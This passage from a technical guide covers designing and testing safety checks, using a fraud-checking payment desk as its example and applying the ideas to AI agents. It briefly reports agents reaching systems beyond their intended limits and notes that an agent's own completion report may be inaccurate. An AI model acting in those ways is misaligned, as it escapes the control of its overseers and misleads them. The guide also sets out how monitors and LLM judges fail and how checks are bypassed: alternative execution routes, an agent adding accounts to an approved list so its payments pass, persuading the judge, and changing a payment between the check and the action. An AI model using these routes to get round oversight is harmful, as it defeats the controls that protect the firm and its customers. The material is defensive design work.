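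Chow's rule can be applied without an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with *c* = 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. The desk likewise needs to know only whether a payment's probability of fraud is below 0.3 per cent, above 41 per cent or in between. The lower threshold is still hard to apply. Among 1,000 payments of a given kind, fraud rates of 0.2 and 0.4 per cent would mean about two and four frauds, so the desk would need many thousands of examples to tell the rates apart.

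Alternatively, the desk can set the thresholds directly on the check's score. It measures the shares of frauds and of legitimate payments that score above each possible threshold, plots them as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and picks the pair of points on the curve with the lowest total cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) reports that this method is equivalent to Chow's in theory and has done better on real data, where nobody knows the exact probabilities. A variant by Pietraszek limits the share of cases the system may leave undecided. For the desk, the limit would be 4 per cent, since its clerks can clear 400 holds a day.

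A model can also learn when to defer. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, a company preprint, trains a model on examples labelled yes, no or "to be determined". It classified 82.6 per cent of 44,597 test cases correctly and was least accurate on those labelled "to be determined". Such a model may detect missing information, but it can't learn the current length of the review queue from its training. Chandrasekaran therefore keeps adjustable thresholds outside the model and records them with each decision, so that an auditor can reconstruct why a case went to review.

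### Fixing the miss rate first

Sometimes there is no agreed way to weigh a missed harm against false alarms. A hospital, for example, may be unwilling to say how many needless alerts it would accept to prevent one fatal overdose. Under the Neyman–Pearson rule, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, the designer doesn't need that number. They set the highest miss rate they will tolerate, then minimise false alarms within that limit.

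To apply it, the desk divides the share of frauds that show a piece of evidence by the share of legitimate payments that show it, which gives the likelihood ratio. The desk restricts the payments with the highest ratios first and stops when it has met the limit on misses.

| Evidence | Share of frauds | Share of legitimate payments | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fraud at usual rate | Chance if fraud is ten times as common |
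|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account and "urgent" | 60% | 0.5% | 120 | 19% | 71% |
| New account only | 30% | 2.5% | 12 | 2.3% | 20% |
| "Urgent" only | 7% | 12% | 0.6 | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| Neither | 3% | 85% | 0.04 | 0.007% | 0.07% |

If the desk tolerates a miss rate of 10 per cent, it restricts every payment to a new account, and 3 per cent of legitimate payments are false positives. With a limit of 5 per cent, it must also restrict "urgent" payments to known accounts. If it restricts all of them, it misses only 3 per cent of frauds, but false positives rise to 15 per cent. This catches 1.4 more frauds a day and adds about 1,200 needless holds. Those holds cost nearly 13,000 for each extra fraud caught, while missing that fraud would have cost 5,000. Limiting the miss rate therefore implicitly puts a price on misses, and the designer may not notice how high it is.

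At the usual fraud rate, the expected-cost rule holds payments to new accounts and passes the rest. If fraud becomes ten times as common, the rule blocks the payments in the first row and also holds the "urgent" payments to known accounts. The Neyman–Pearson rule restricts the same payments in both cases, because its ratios don't depend on the fraud rate.

Minimizing expected cost suits the payment desk, where losses can be measured in money and average out over thousands of payments. The Neyman–Pearson rule is better when a single miss could be catastrophic, when a regulator sets the miss rate, or when nobody can estimate how often attacks will come. Because the rule limits only the miss rate, the number of misses still grows with the number of attacks.

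Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson result to AI judges. If blocking doesn't affect later proposals, no combination of judges can do better than the best possible rule for the information they share. Real judges do worse than that rule, so adding a second model may still help. New information can make a better rule possible.

### Setting the threshold from examples

A designer who wants a payment check to have a miss rate of at most 5 per cent has to find the threshold that achieves it. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for finding this threshold from past cases, without assuming that the scores are accurate probabilities.

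1. Collect *n* known frauds that played no part in building the check, and have the check score each one.
2. For each possible threshold, count the frauds that score below it. Call this number *k*.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than the target.

*CORA* (2026), which uses the method for agents that operate phone apps, explains that the extra 1 counts the next, unseen case as a miss. If that case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely, the expected miss rate on the new case can't exceed the target.

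With 99 past frauds and a target of 5 per cent, the threshold may miss up to four frauds. With 19, it may miss none. With 18, even a threshold that catches them all gives 1/19, or 5.3 per cent, so meeting the target means blocking everything. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which calibrates separate thresholds for different parts of a tool call, states that no target below 1/(*n* + 1) is achievable from *n* cases. The designer therefore has to pool a rare category with others or block it.

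This explains why all 23 judges in Ray's test blocked everything at a 5 per cent target. He had 35 harmful examples and calibrated on half of them at a time, which is too few for even a perfect judge to avoid this. At a 10 per cent target, the threshold still had to catch every calibration example, so one harmful item with an unusually low score could lower it sharply. At that target, Gemma-2-9B, his reference judge, missed 1 per cent of harmful items but blocked 78 per cent of compliant ones. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure for compliant items could be from 66 to 90 per cent.

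Better judges can block far fewer acceptable calls. On a smaller set of 60 tool calls, also with a 10 per cent target, a model with 3 billion parameters blocked 58 per cent of acceptable calls, while one with 7 billion blocked only 3 per cent. Ray treats that set as a rough probe. The items in the main test were instructions with no record of the agent's earlier actions, so neither result predicts how a judge would perform in use.

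Pooling categories avoids the shortage of examples but can hide a high miss rate in one category. Suppose the desk has 380 past frauds on invoices and 20 on salaries. A pooled target of 5 per cent allows 19 misses, and all 19 could be among the 20 salary frauds.

The guarantee also covers only the average miss rate over possible sets of past cases, so a desk with an unlucky set may get a threshold that misses more. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stronger version that holds for all but a small, chosen fraction of sets, but it requires a stricter threshold and usually more data. With 19 past frauds, a desk can guarantee an average miss rate of 5 per cent, but it needs at least 59 to be 95 per cent confident that its own miss rate is no higher than 5 per cent.

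Long tasks need even more data. The earlier limit of 0.25 per cent per attempt, which keeps the total risk over 20 attempts to 5 per cent, requires at least 399 past frauds. Ray shows that a designer can instead calibrate on whole tasks, counting a task as one miss if any harmful step gets through. This takes as few as 19 tasks, but they must resemble future tasks as a whole.

The method fails when new cases are unlike the old ones, as happens when attackers change their behaviour. It also requires, as *NL2RCtrl* (2026) sets out, that a more conservative setting never increases the loss and that the most conservative setting meets the target. For example, blocking every payment meets a target for missed fraud, but holding back every ambulance would not meet a target for deaths.

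### How much of a plan to judge at once

An AI agent often plans several actions ahead, and a check can examine them one at a time or in batches. Batches need fewer calls to the judge and seem to give it more context. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026), a preprint, tests whether batching makes the judge more accurate.

The researchers took correct plans and replaced one action in each with a wrong one that the software would still accept, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer hadn't requested. Six language models then judged the faulty and correct versions in stretches of one to eight actions, with the altered action always last. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B on retail tasks.

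| Actions reviewed at once | Faulty plans rejected | Correct plans rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 34.6 points |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 60.2 points |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 34.7 points |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 10.8 points |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.5 points |

On longer stretches, the judge rejected almost everything, so its results on faulty plans alone make longer stretches look better. All six judges separated faulty from correct plans best at one or two actions, both on retail tasks and on tasks that involve several apps. Stronger models also rejected too many correct plans on longer stretches. On single retail actions, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 98.5 per cent of the faulty plans and 3.2 per cent of the correct ones, but at eight actions it rejected every plan, faulty or correct.

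Much of the trouble comes from missing information. A judge reviewing eight planned actions can't see what the earlier ones returned, because the agent hasn't carried them out yet. When Han and colleagues supplied those results from a recorded run, Llama rejected only 29.0 per cent of correct eight-action retail plans. A real check can't have the results in advance. Supplying them also helped less on the app tasks, so missing information doesn't explain all of the trouble.

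The retail test had only 31 correct plans, so small differences are unreliable, but the rise from 19.4 to 93.5 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. Putting the wrong action last also inflated the results for long stretches. One smaller model caught every error at the end of an eight-action stretch but only 23.7 per cent of those in fourth place.

These results complicate the earlier advice to evaluate linked steps together, such as copying files and then deleting the originals. An exact rule can cover both steps and block the deletion until the copy exists. A language-model judge will probably do better assessing the deletion once it has the result of the copy.

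### Votes between detectors

Suppose the desk has three fraud detectors, each of which misses 10 per cent of frauds and flags 1 per cent of legitimate payments. The desk can act when any detector flags a payment, or only when at least two do. If the detectors' errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Frauds missed | Legitimate payments flagged | Daily cost if the desk holds | Daily cost if it blocks |
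|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 1% | 16,300 | 30,000 |
| Any of three | 0.1% | 3.0% | 9,800 | 59,400 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 8,000 | 3,400 |

Acting on any flag gives the fewest misses, but blocking on that basis would be very expensive because it would stop almost 300 legitimate payments a day. The two-threshold rule gives the same answer. A payment with exactly one flag has only a 0.18 per cent chance of being fraudulent, because the other two detectors did not flag it. With two flags, the chance is 62 per cent, which is enough to block. Also holding every payment with one flag would cost the desk about 1,800 a day more. The desk might accept that cost if it suspected that a fraudster could fool two detectors at once.

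#### When detectors err together

Detectors' errors are rarely independent. If all three detectors always make the same mistakes, voting does no better than a single detector. If 5 per cent of frauds look so ordinary that every detector misses them, the any-of-three rule misses just over 5 per cent of frauds instead of 0.1 per cent. Requiring two votes can do worse than using a single detector. If misses always come in pairs, with each pair of detectors missing a different 5 per cent of frauds, the vote misses 15 per cent while each detector alone misses 10 per cent.

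Repeated verdicts from one model are a particularly poor substitute for separate detectors. Han and colleagues also combined each judge's verdicts on the same plan across the five lengths they tested. With Llama on retail tasks, stopping a plan after any single rejection stopped every plan, faulty or correct. A majority vote rejected 88.5 per cent of the faulty plans and 61.3 per cent of the correct ones, which is worse overall than reviewing two actions at a time.

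#### What process plants do

Process plants have long used voting among sensors to decide when a safety trip should shut the plant down. For example, three sensors may measure the pressure in one vessel, and the trip shuts the plant down when any two read too high. A single faulty sensor then can't cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one. Needless shutdowns matter because they stop production, and because stopping and restarting a plant has its own risks.

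The sensors in such a vote measure the same quantity. A dangerous temperature has its own trip, which works whatever the pressure sensors show. When detectors vote, none of them can block a payment alone. If the desk made its list of blocked accounts one vote among three, it would pay a known fraudster whenever the other two detectors found nothing. It should let three models that read the same fields vote, and let a match on the account list stop a payment by itself.

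Engineers also have to decide what happens when one of the three sensors is out of service. With the detectors in the example, acting when either of the remaining two raises an alarm would miss 1 per cent of frauds and flag 2 per cent of legitimate payments. Acting only when both do would miss 19 per cent of frauds and flag 0.01 per cent of legitimate payments.

### Whether anyone may override a block

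Designers disagree about how often a check should impose a hard block, which nobody can override at the point of use. In *AgentTrust*, a single-author preprint from June, Yang (2026) argues that a check on AI agents should never hard-block a harmless action. His system has four outcomes. "Allow" and "warn" both let the action run, "review" holds it for a person, and "block" refuses it. When a case is uncertain but the action is probably harmless, the system may warn or ask for a review, but not block it.

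Yang tested five language-model judges on three collections of actions and found no hard blocks of harmless actions. A simulated stream of 45,000 actions also produced none, but it replayed recorded verdicts, so its length adds little evidence. The published counts and percentages suggest that the three collections contain about 380 different harmless actions. With zero errors in 380, the true error rate could be as high as 0.8 per cent, or about 80 wrong blocks a day at the payment desk. The actions were also curated test cases, and Yang set the confidence thresholds by hand for each model provider.

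His results do support letting a judge restrict an action only when it is confident. In an earlier version, the judge reviewed every action that the rules had not blocked, and the system applied the stricter verdict. The share of harmless actions that received a warning or worse rose from 2.3 to 9.0 per cent. In the new version, the judge could only make the rules' verdict stricter, and only when it was confident. On a separate set of 630 actions, the share for harmless actions stayed at 2.1 per cent, while the share of dangerous actions that the system allowed or merely warned about fell from 6.1 to 0.9 per cent.

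On 189 actions unlike those the rules were written for, the rules alone blocked or triggered warnings for 22.4 per cent of the harmless ones. A judge that could only add restrictions could not correct those errors. Together, the rules and judge gave the right verdict about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the best judge alone. Yang therefore lets the judge replace the rules' verdict on such actions. The check is then no longer downgrade-only, so it loses the protection this gave against attackers who persuade the judge.

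No program can guarantee that it will never block a harmless action, because it can't reliably identify which actions are harmless. Yang himself points out that an engineer debugging a fault and a thief may type the same command to read a password. A system that never blocks the engineer's command can't block the thief's based on its text. It has to either issue a warning, which lets the theft go ahead, or rely on a reviewer to notice the theft.

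Designers who expect manipulation or hurried users prefer hard blocks because a person under pressure can't override them. An attacker who has misled an agent may also mislead the person who approves its actions, and the Citigroup trader overrode hundreds of warnings without reading the list. But a hard block also stops the action in the rare case when the person is right to proceed, as the nearly hard stop on drug orders did when it delayed treatment.

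Much of the dispute depends on how often people override a correct warning. Suppose the desk's users override soft warnings on 30 per cent of frauds and never abandon a legitimate payment because of one. If we ignore reading time, a warning costs 0.3 × 5,000*p* = 1,500*p*, so a hard block is cheaper when the chance of fraud is above 12 per cent. If fraudsters learn to talk users through the warning and the override rate rises to 90 per cent, that threshold falls to 4 per cent. If careful users override only 5 per cent, it rises to 44 per cent. A desk can measure its override rate by recording overrides and later checking which of those payments were fraudulent.

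Nobody at the point of use can override a hard block, but the firm can still provide an appeal. For example, a colleague who has had no contact with the payer could call a number already on file and then authorise a new payment. An appeal takes longer than clicking through a warning, so it suits payments that can wait a few hours. For an urgent prescription, it works only if a pharmacist can decide at once.

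## Finding the ways past the check and testing that it still works

A check can give the right verdict and still fail to stop an action. The payment may go out by another route, or change after the check has passed it. The check may read a different version of the payment from the one the bank receives, or judge separately several payments that do harm only together. It may also have stopped running. Each of these failures has its own signs and its own remedy. (All figures for the payment desk in this section are invented.)

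### Listing the routes to execution

Diagrams of a payment system usually show only the normal route, from the proposal through the check to the bank. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a preprint from a security company, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe a method for finding the other routes. It starts with the effect that needs to be controlled, such as money leaving the firm's account, and works backwards to every combination of powers that could produce it. The list has to include rarely used powers, such as updating the software, recovering a lost password, overriding a decision or switching off the check.

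Wu and colleagues define a bypass as an action taken by a route that doesn't go through the check. The check may have refused the same action a moment earlier, so a block shows only that one route is closed. To test a claim that the check is final, let *R* be the set of all routes by which a payment can go out, including those that somebody would first have to open.

- The check can't be bypassed if every route in *R* goes through it.
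- The check has full veto coverage if a block stops the payment on every route in *R*.

Both tests also require at least one route in *R*, because any check would pass them trivially if *R* were empty. The payment desk might draw up the following list.

| Route | Who can use it | Goes through the check | A block stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal payment queue | payment system | yes | yes |
| Normal queue with the check set to log only | administrator | yes | no |
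| Retry after the bank rejects a payment | payment system | no | no |
| Salary file sent straight to the bank | payroll office | no | no |
| Payment typed into the bank's website | two senior clerks | no | no |

The check runs on two of the five routes and can stop payments on only one. Even if 99 per cent of payments use the normal queue, a fraudster needs only one of the other routes.

The list should also show who could use each route alone. Wu and colleagues give the example of an appliance that produces digital signatures. On its normal route, one party issues the command and another controls the check, so neither can produce a signature alone. But the party that maintains the appliance can install new software and sign through a maintenance function, so the check isn't final, even though nobody on the normal route can avoid it. Adding approvers doesn't help if one administrator controls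 all their accounts, because they count as one party.

For each party, the designer can ask whether it could change the check's rule, switch the check off, go around it, or supply all the information the check relies on. The last is easy to overlook. If the desk's check passes payments to accounts on a list of known suppliers, and an AI agent can add accounts to that list, the agent can make a payment pass without tampering with the check.

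When Wu and colleagues applied the method to their own company's protocol, the normal route needed five separately controlled parties, but a route that began by replacing certificates needed only three. They leave open whether the deployed product can be bypassed. The method can't find a route that nobody thought to list. A list for an AI agent should include its network connections as well as its tools, because in several incidents in 2026 agents reached systems outside their intended limits.

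The surest remedy is to give the bank password only to the executor and have it refuse any payment that lacks a recent verdict. Retries and salary files then have to go through the executor too. If the desk still uses the bank's website in emergencies, someone can review each of those payments the next day.

A payment on the bank statement with no matching verdict in the check's log is the clearest sign of a bypass. It isn't proof, because the log may have lost an entry, but someone should investigate it the same day.

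### Changes between the check and the action

Suppose the desk checks a payment to a known supplier at noon and sends it at four. At two, someone changes the account number in the supplier's record. If the executor looks up the account number when it sends the payment, the money goes to an account that the check never examined.

In the preprint *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared ways of closing this gap. They used 16 operations that an AI agent might perform on a company's computers, such as deleting an unused file or granting someone an approved role. A script proposed the correct action, and in most trials another program changed the data just before the action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others were harmless. They tested each method in 3,520 trials, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change.

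| What the system tested | Unsafe actions, as a share of all trials | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% | 0% |
| The safety condition, in a separate step beforehand | 45.5% | 0% |
| At the moment of writing, whether any tracked data had changed | 0% | 100% |
| At the moment of writing, whether the record's version had changed | 0% | 80% |
| At the moment of writing, whether the safety condition still held | 0% | 0% |
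| The same, but with permission checked beforehand by another service | 9.1% | 0% |

Checking in a separate step was no better than not checking, because the change always came after the check. Checking again at the moment of writing left no time for such a change, but the number of needless stops depended on what the system compared. At the payment desk, a version test would stop a payment because someone had corrected the supplier's phone number, while a test of the condition would stop it only if a relevant fact, such as the account number, had changed.

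These rates come from an artificial test. The researchers chose the mix of harmless changes, which determines the 80 per cent, and forced each change into the gap. When changes came at random times, a separate check just before writing let unsafe actions through in at most 0.2 per cent of attempts. A late check may therefore be enough against accidents, but not against someone who can choose when to make the change.

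Retesting the condition also protects only against the dangers that the condition covers. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that the conditions didn't mention, and the condition test let through every unsafe action. The version test caught three of the five. The other two involved data stored elsewhere, for example a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete. Adding a search for references didn't fully solve this, because if another program was adding a reference at the same moment, the deletion still went ahead in all 100 trials. The deletion was prevented only when both programs had to lock the file's record before acting.

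The version test also has to use a version number that the system recorded itself. When language models supplied the number, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to an unsafe action, compared with none when the system's own record was used. One model gave the wrong version in 43.7 per cent of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number matched the new version by chance.

The desk can avoid most of these problems by sending exactly the payment that it checked, instead of looking up the details again. Just before sending, it should recheck any fact that may have changed, such as whether the account is now on the blocked list. An edit to the supplier record between the check and the payment is a warning sign, and a changed account number is a good reason to hold the payment.

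The message after a block affects what an agent does next. Zheng and colleagues gave four small language models different messages after blocks where no retry was safe. The models tried again after 48.2 per cent of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown an outdated copy of the data. They tried again after 1.6 per cent when the message gave the failed condition and its current value. The check should still examine every retry.

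### When the check reads a different version

A German supplier sends an invoice for "8.400" euros, using a full stop to separate the thousands. The check reads this as eight euros and forty cents and passes it. The program that prepares the bank's file reads it correctly and pays 8,400. Nothing changed between the check and the payment, but the check approved a different amount from the one that was paid.

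The same problem arises whenever two programs interpret the same request separately. A check might read an invoice's text while the executor uses the data attached to it, or it might read the total of a batch while the bank receives each line.

Leaving information out can also change what a rule means. Ferrando gives the example of a time limit counted in events. Suppose a rule requires an approval within the last six events. If a filter removes routine messages before they reach the check, an old approval appears more recent than it is. If the task number is missing, the check may also treat one task's approval as another's.

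To prevent this, the desk can convert each proposal once into a fixed set of fields and give those same fields to every check and to the executor. If the conversion is ambiguous, the desk holds the payment. The check can also record a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the fields, and the executor can refuse any payment whose fingerprint doesn't match.

A good test is to write the same payment in several ways, with different separators, currencies and spacing, and see whether the verdict changes. In live use, the desk can compare the amount and account in the check's log with those on the bank statement.

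### Steps that are harmless one at a time

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars. Some customers try to avoid the report by making several smaller deposits, which is a crime even if the money is legal. Banks therefore have to add up the cash deposits they know were made by or for the same person on one business day, and report the total if it is above 10,000 dollars. A customer can still spread the deposits over several days or send other people, so banks also look for suspicious patterns. But a shop that takes in 9,000 dollars in cash every day will produce much the same pattern without trying to avoid the report.

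A payment desk has the same problem when it decides which payments to add together. Suppose a fraudster requests ten payments of 4,900, each to a different account. Each payment is below the limit of 5,000, and a daily total for each account catches none of them, although together they come to 49,000. Totals by invoice, requester or account owner might catch them.

A fraudster can also get around a daily limit that resets at midnight. If the limit for an account is 20,000, they can take 18,000 at ten to midnight and another 18,000 at ten past. Checking the total over the previous 24 hours would catch the second payment.

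A cluster of payments just below a limit is a sign of splitting. If the desk normally handles 40 payments a day between 4,500 and 5,000 and suddenly handles 90, someone may have learned the limit. Some may still be legitimate, for example if a supplier prices its standard package at 4,950.

#### Combining different powers

Splitting repeats one kind of action, but two different powers can also be dangerous together. Suppose one AI agent can edit suppliers' bank details and another can pay approved suppliers. Neither alone can send money to an account of its choice, but together they can do so by changing a supplier's account number and then paying that supplier.

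Spera (2026) proves in a single-author preprint, *Safety is Non-Compositional*, that this can happen even when each part is safe. The proof needs only three capabilities, *u₁*, *u₂* and *f*, and one rule, that anyone with both *u₁* and *u₂* also gains *f*. If *f* is forbidden, a component with only *u₁* is safe and so is one with only *u₂*, but the two together are unsafe. Testing each agent separately therefore can't establish that a group of agents is safe. Spera acknowledges that similar results have long existed in logic and computer security.

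The designer has to test the agents in combination by listing everything they can do together, adding whatever those capabilities make possible, and repeating the second step until nothing new appears. If the final list includes a forbidden capability, the combination is unsafe. The list is quick to compute even for a large system.

Spera also suggests listing the minimal unsafe sets of capabilities, which would become safe if any one capability were removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include one of these sets. Compiling the complete list can be impractical for a large system, but a desk with a dozen tools could probably do it by hand.

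The method depends on knowing all the rules that turn some capabilities into others. It also assumes that taking a capability away never makes a safe system unsafe. The earlier example of copying and deleting files breaks that assumption, because blocking the copy made the deletion harmful.

Spera found that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks contained a step that needed several earlier results together. Such dependencies seem common, though the figure doesn't measure how often they are dangerous. At the desk, a check could hold any payment to a supplier whose account number changed in the last 30 days. This would stop the dangerous combination while letting both agents do their ordinary work.

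### Removing a check that seemed unnecessary

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) attributes the accidents partly to safeguards that the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left out. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous state. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and chose not to duplicate all of that hardware.

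In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays and then corrected it to "e" for electrons. She finished the correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software did not detect the change, so some settings followed the old entry and others the new one. The screen showed the settings as "verified". The patient should have received 180 rads but, based on later simulations, may have received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. A second patient at the same hospital died after the same error in April.

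The Therac-20 contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, when new students used it. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced this to unusual ways of editing the settings. The error could kill a patient on the Therac-25, but it was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on.

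Each trip was a sign that the hardware had stopped something the software missed. Nobody realized this until after the accidents, and Leveson and Turner don't report whether AECL had any records of the trips. Before removing a check, a payment desk should find out which payments only that check has stopped, and why.

AECL planned more than 20 changes, including a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single high pulse, independently of the software. In January 1987, before hospitals had received the changes, a patient in Yakima, Washington, received an overdose because of a different software error. An AECL manager said that the planned changes would have prevented this accident too. He was referring to the software and hardware changes together, so his statement doesn't show that the circuit alone would have been enough. But a circuit that measures the beam can stop an overdose whatever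 software error causes it, while correcting one error leaves the others in place.

In *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) reports that software still often replaces or controls hardware backups. She found that operators of some newer systems could turn off alarms with nothing to indicate that they were off. Her general principle is that a system should be easy to put into a safe state and hard to put into an unsafe one. At the desk, any clerk might be allowed to switch the check on, while switching it off would take two people. A notice on every clerk's screen could show when the check is off, and it could come back on automatically after an hour.

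### How long a dead check goes unnoticed

If a check normally stops many actions, a long gap without a stop suggests that it has failed. The desk's check in the section on false positives held 118 payments a day, or about five an hour. If holds come at random, the chance of three hours without one is less than one in a million, so a gap that long should trigger an alarm. A check that normally holds one payment a month gives no such warning, because even when it works, it has about a 5 per cent chance of holding none for three months.

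For a check that rarely fires, the desk has to rely on tests. Suppose a silent fault arises 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average. With one test a year, there is about a 10 per cent chance that a fault arises between two tests. On average it arises halfway through the year and leaves the check dead for six months. The check is therefore dead for about 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of the time. In general, if *λ* is the number of faults per year and *T* the number of years between tests,

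share of time dead ≈ *λT*/2,

as long as *λT* is small. With monthly tests, the share falls to 0.1 × (1/12)/2, or about 0.4 per cent.

A check misses every bad action while it is dead, in addition to those it misses while working. If *q* is the share of time the check is dead and *β* is its miss rate when working, its overall miss rate is *q* + (1 − *q*)*β*.

| Time between tests | Share of time dead | Overall miss rate if *β* is 1% | Overall miss rate if *β* is 0.1% |
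|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| One month | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| One week | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| One day | 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

With yearly tests, making the check ten times more accurate reduces the overall miss rate only from 6.0 to 5.1 per cent. Testing the original check every month reduces the rate to 1.4 per cent and probably costs less. The overall rate also doesn't show when the misses happen. Every fraud attempted while the check is not working gets past it.

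The calculation assumes that each test finds every fault and that someone repairs it at once. Suppose monthly tests find only 80 per cent of faults, and the rest go unnoticed until a full inspection every five years. The check is then not working for 0.8 × 0.1/24 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 5/2, or about 5.3 per cent of the time, which is slightly more than with one complete test a year.

Assuming a constant fault rate makes more sense for a part that fails at random than for software, which often breaks when somebody changes it or something it depends on. The desk should therefore test the check after every change as well as on a schedule.

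### Tests with known-bad inputs

Every rule needs at least one test payment that it must stop. For the 5,000 limit, the desk can send one payment of 5,001 and one of exactly 5,000, which the rule should pass. Together, these tests would show if someone had changed the limit or reversed the comparison.

Each test payment should break only one rule. If a payment of 9,000 is over the limit and also goes to an account on the blocked list, the account rule will stop it even when the limit check isn't working, and the test will seem to succeed.

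The tests also have to cover how the system handles errors. Leveson observes that many, perhaps most, of the errors in software already in use are in the error-handling code. The desk can send an invoice without an amount, make the language model's service time out, and return a reply in the wrong format. In each case it should see whether the outcome is the one the designer chose, including where the designer chose to fail open.

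Testing a copy of the check on a developer's computer can't show whether the live check is switched on. At least some tests should use the live routes, including each retry, batch and emergency route on the list. The test payments should go to an account that belongs to the firm, so that a failed test costs only a transfer fee. Someone then has to confirm that no money moved, because a verdict of "block" doesn't prove that the executor stopped the payment.

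A program can send one test payment for each rule every night. The tests should vary in amount and wording, or the check may end up with an exception for them. Clerks also need to be able to recognise a held test, so that they don't spend time handling it as a real payment.

### Trial running without enforcement

The desk can try out a new check on live payments by recording its verdicts without acting on them. Besides the false positives discussed earlier, this trial measures how often the check fails to return a verdict and how much time it adds. It also shows where live data differ from the old records the designer used, for example in a field that one department leaves empty.

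Such a trial doesn't test whether a block actually stops the executor, or how fraudsters respond to one. After the trial, the desk could let the check hold a random 5 per cent of the payments it flags, and increase the share as long as clerks can keep up. Always enforcing the block on known-bad payments would show whether the check is connected to the executor.

A trial can also run too long. A check left in log-only mode evaluates every payment without stopping any, and its log looks just like that of a working check. The desk should set an end date for the trial and display the mode beside every verdict.

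### Recording which check decided

If the log contains only the final outcome, nobody can tell which checks are still useful or even running. For each payment, the desk should record every check's verdict, including "no answer", and mark which verdicts determined the outcome. It should also record the version of each rule, the exact payment the checks examined, and the name of anyone who later released it.

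The desk can then compare its log with the bank statement every day.

| What the comparison shows | Likely failure | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A payment with no verdict | bypass, or a lost log entry | the list of routes |
| A payment that a check blocked | a block that the executor ignored, or a second route | the executor and the mode of the check |
| A payment with a different amount or account | a change after checking, or two readings of one request | the fingerprint and the conversion |
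| A check with no objections for unusually long | a dead check, or a rule that no longer fits the payments | the latest known-bad test |

The bank statement is valuable because the payment system doesn't write it. If the executor kept the only record of its payments, a fault in the executor could both send a payment and leave it unrecorded. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish the power to carry out an action from the power to determine the official account of it. An AI agent's report that it has completed a task is therefore a poor substitute for a record kept by the system it acted on.
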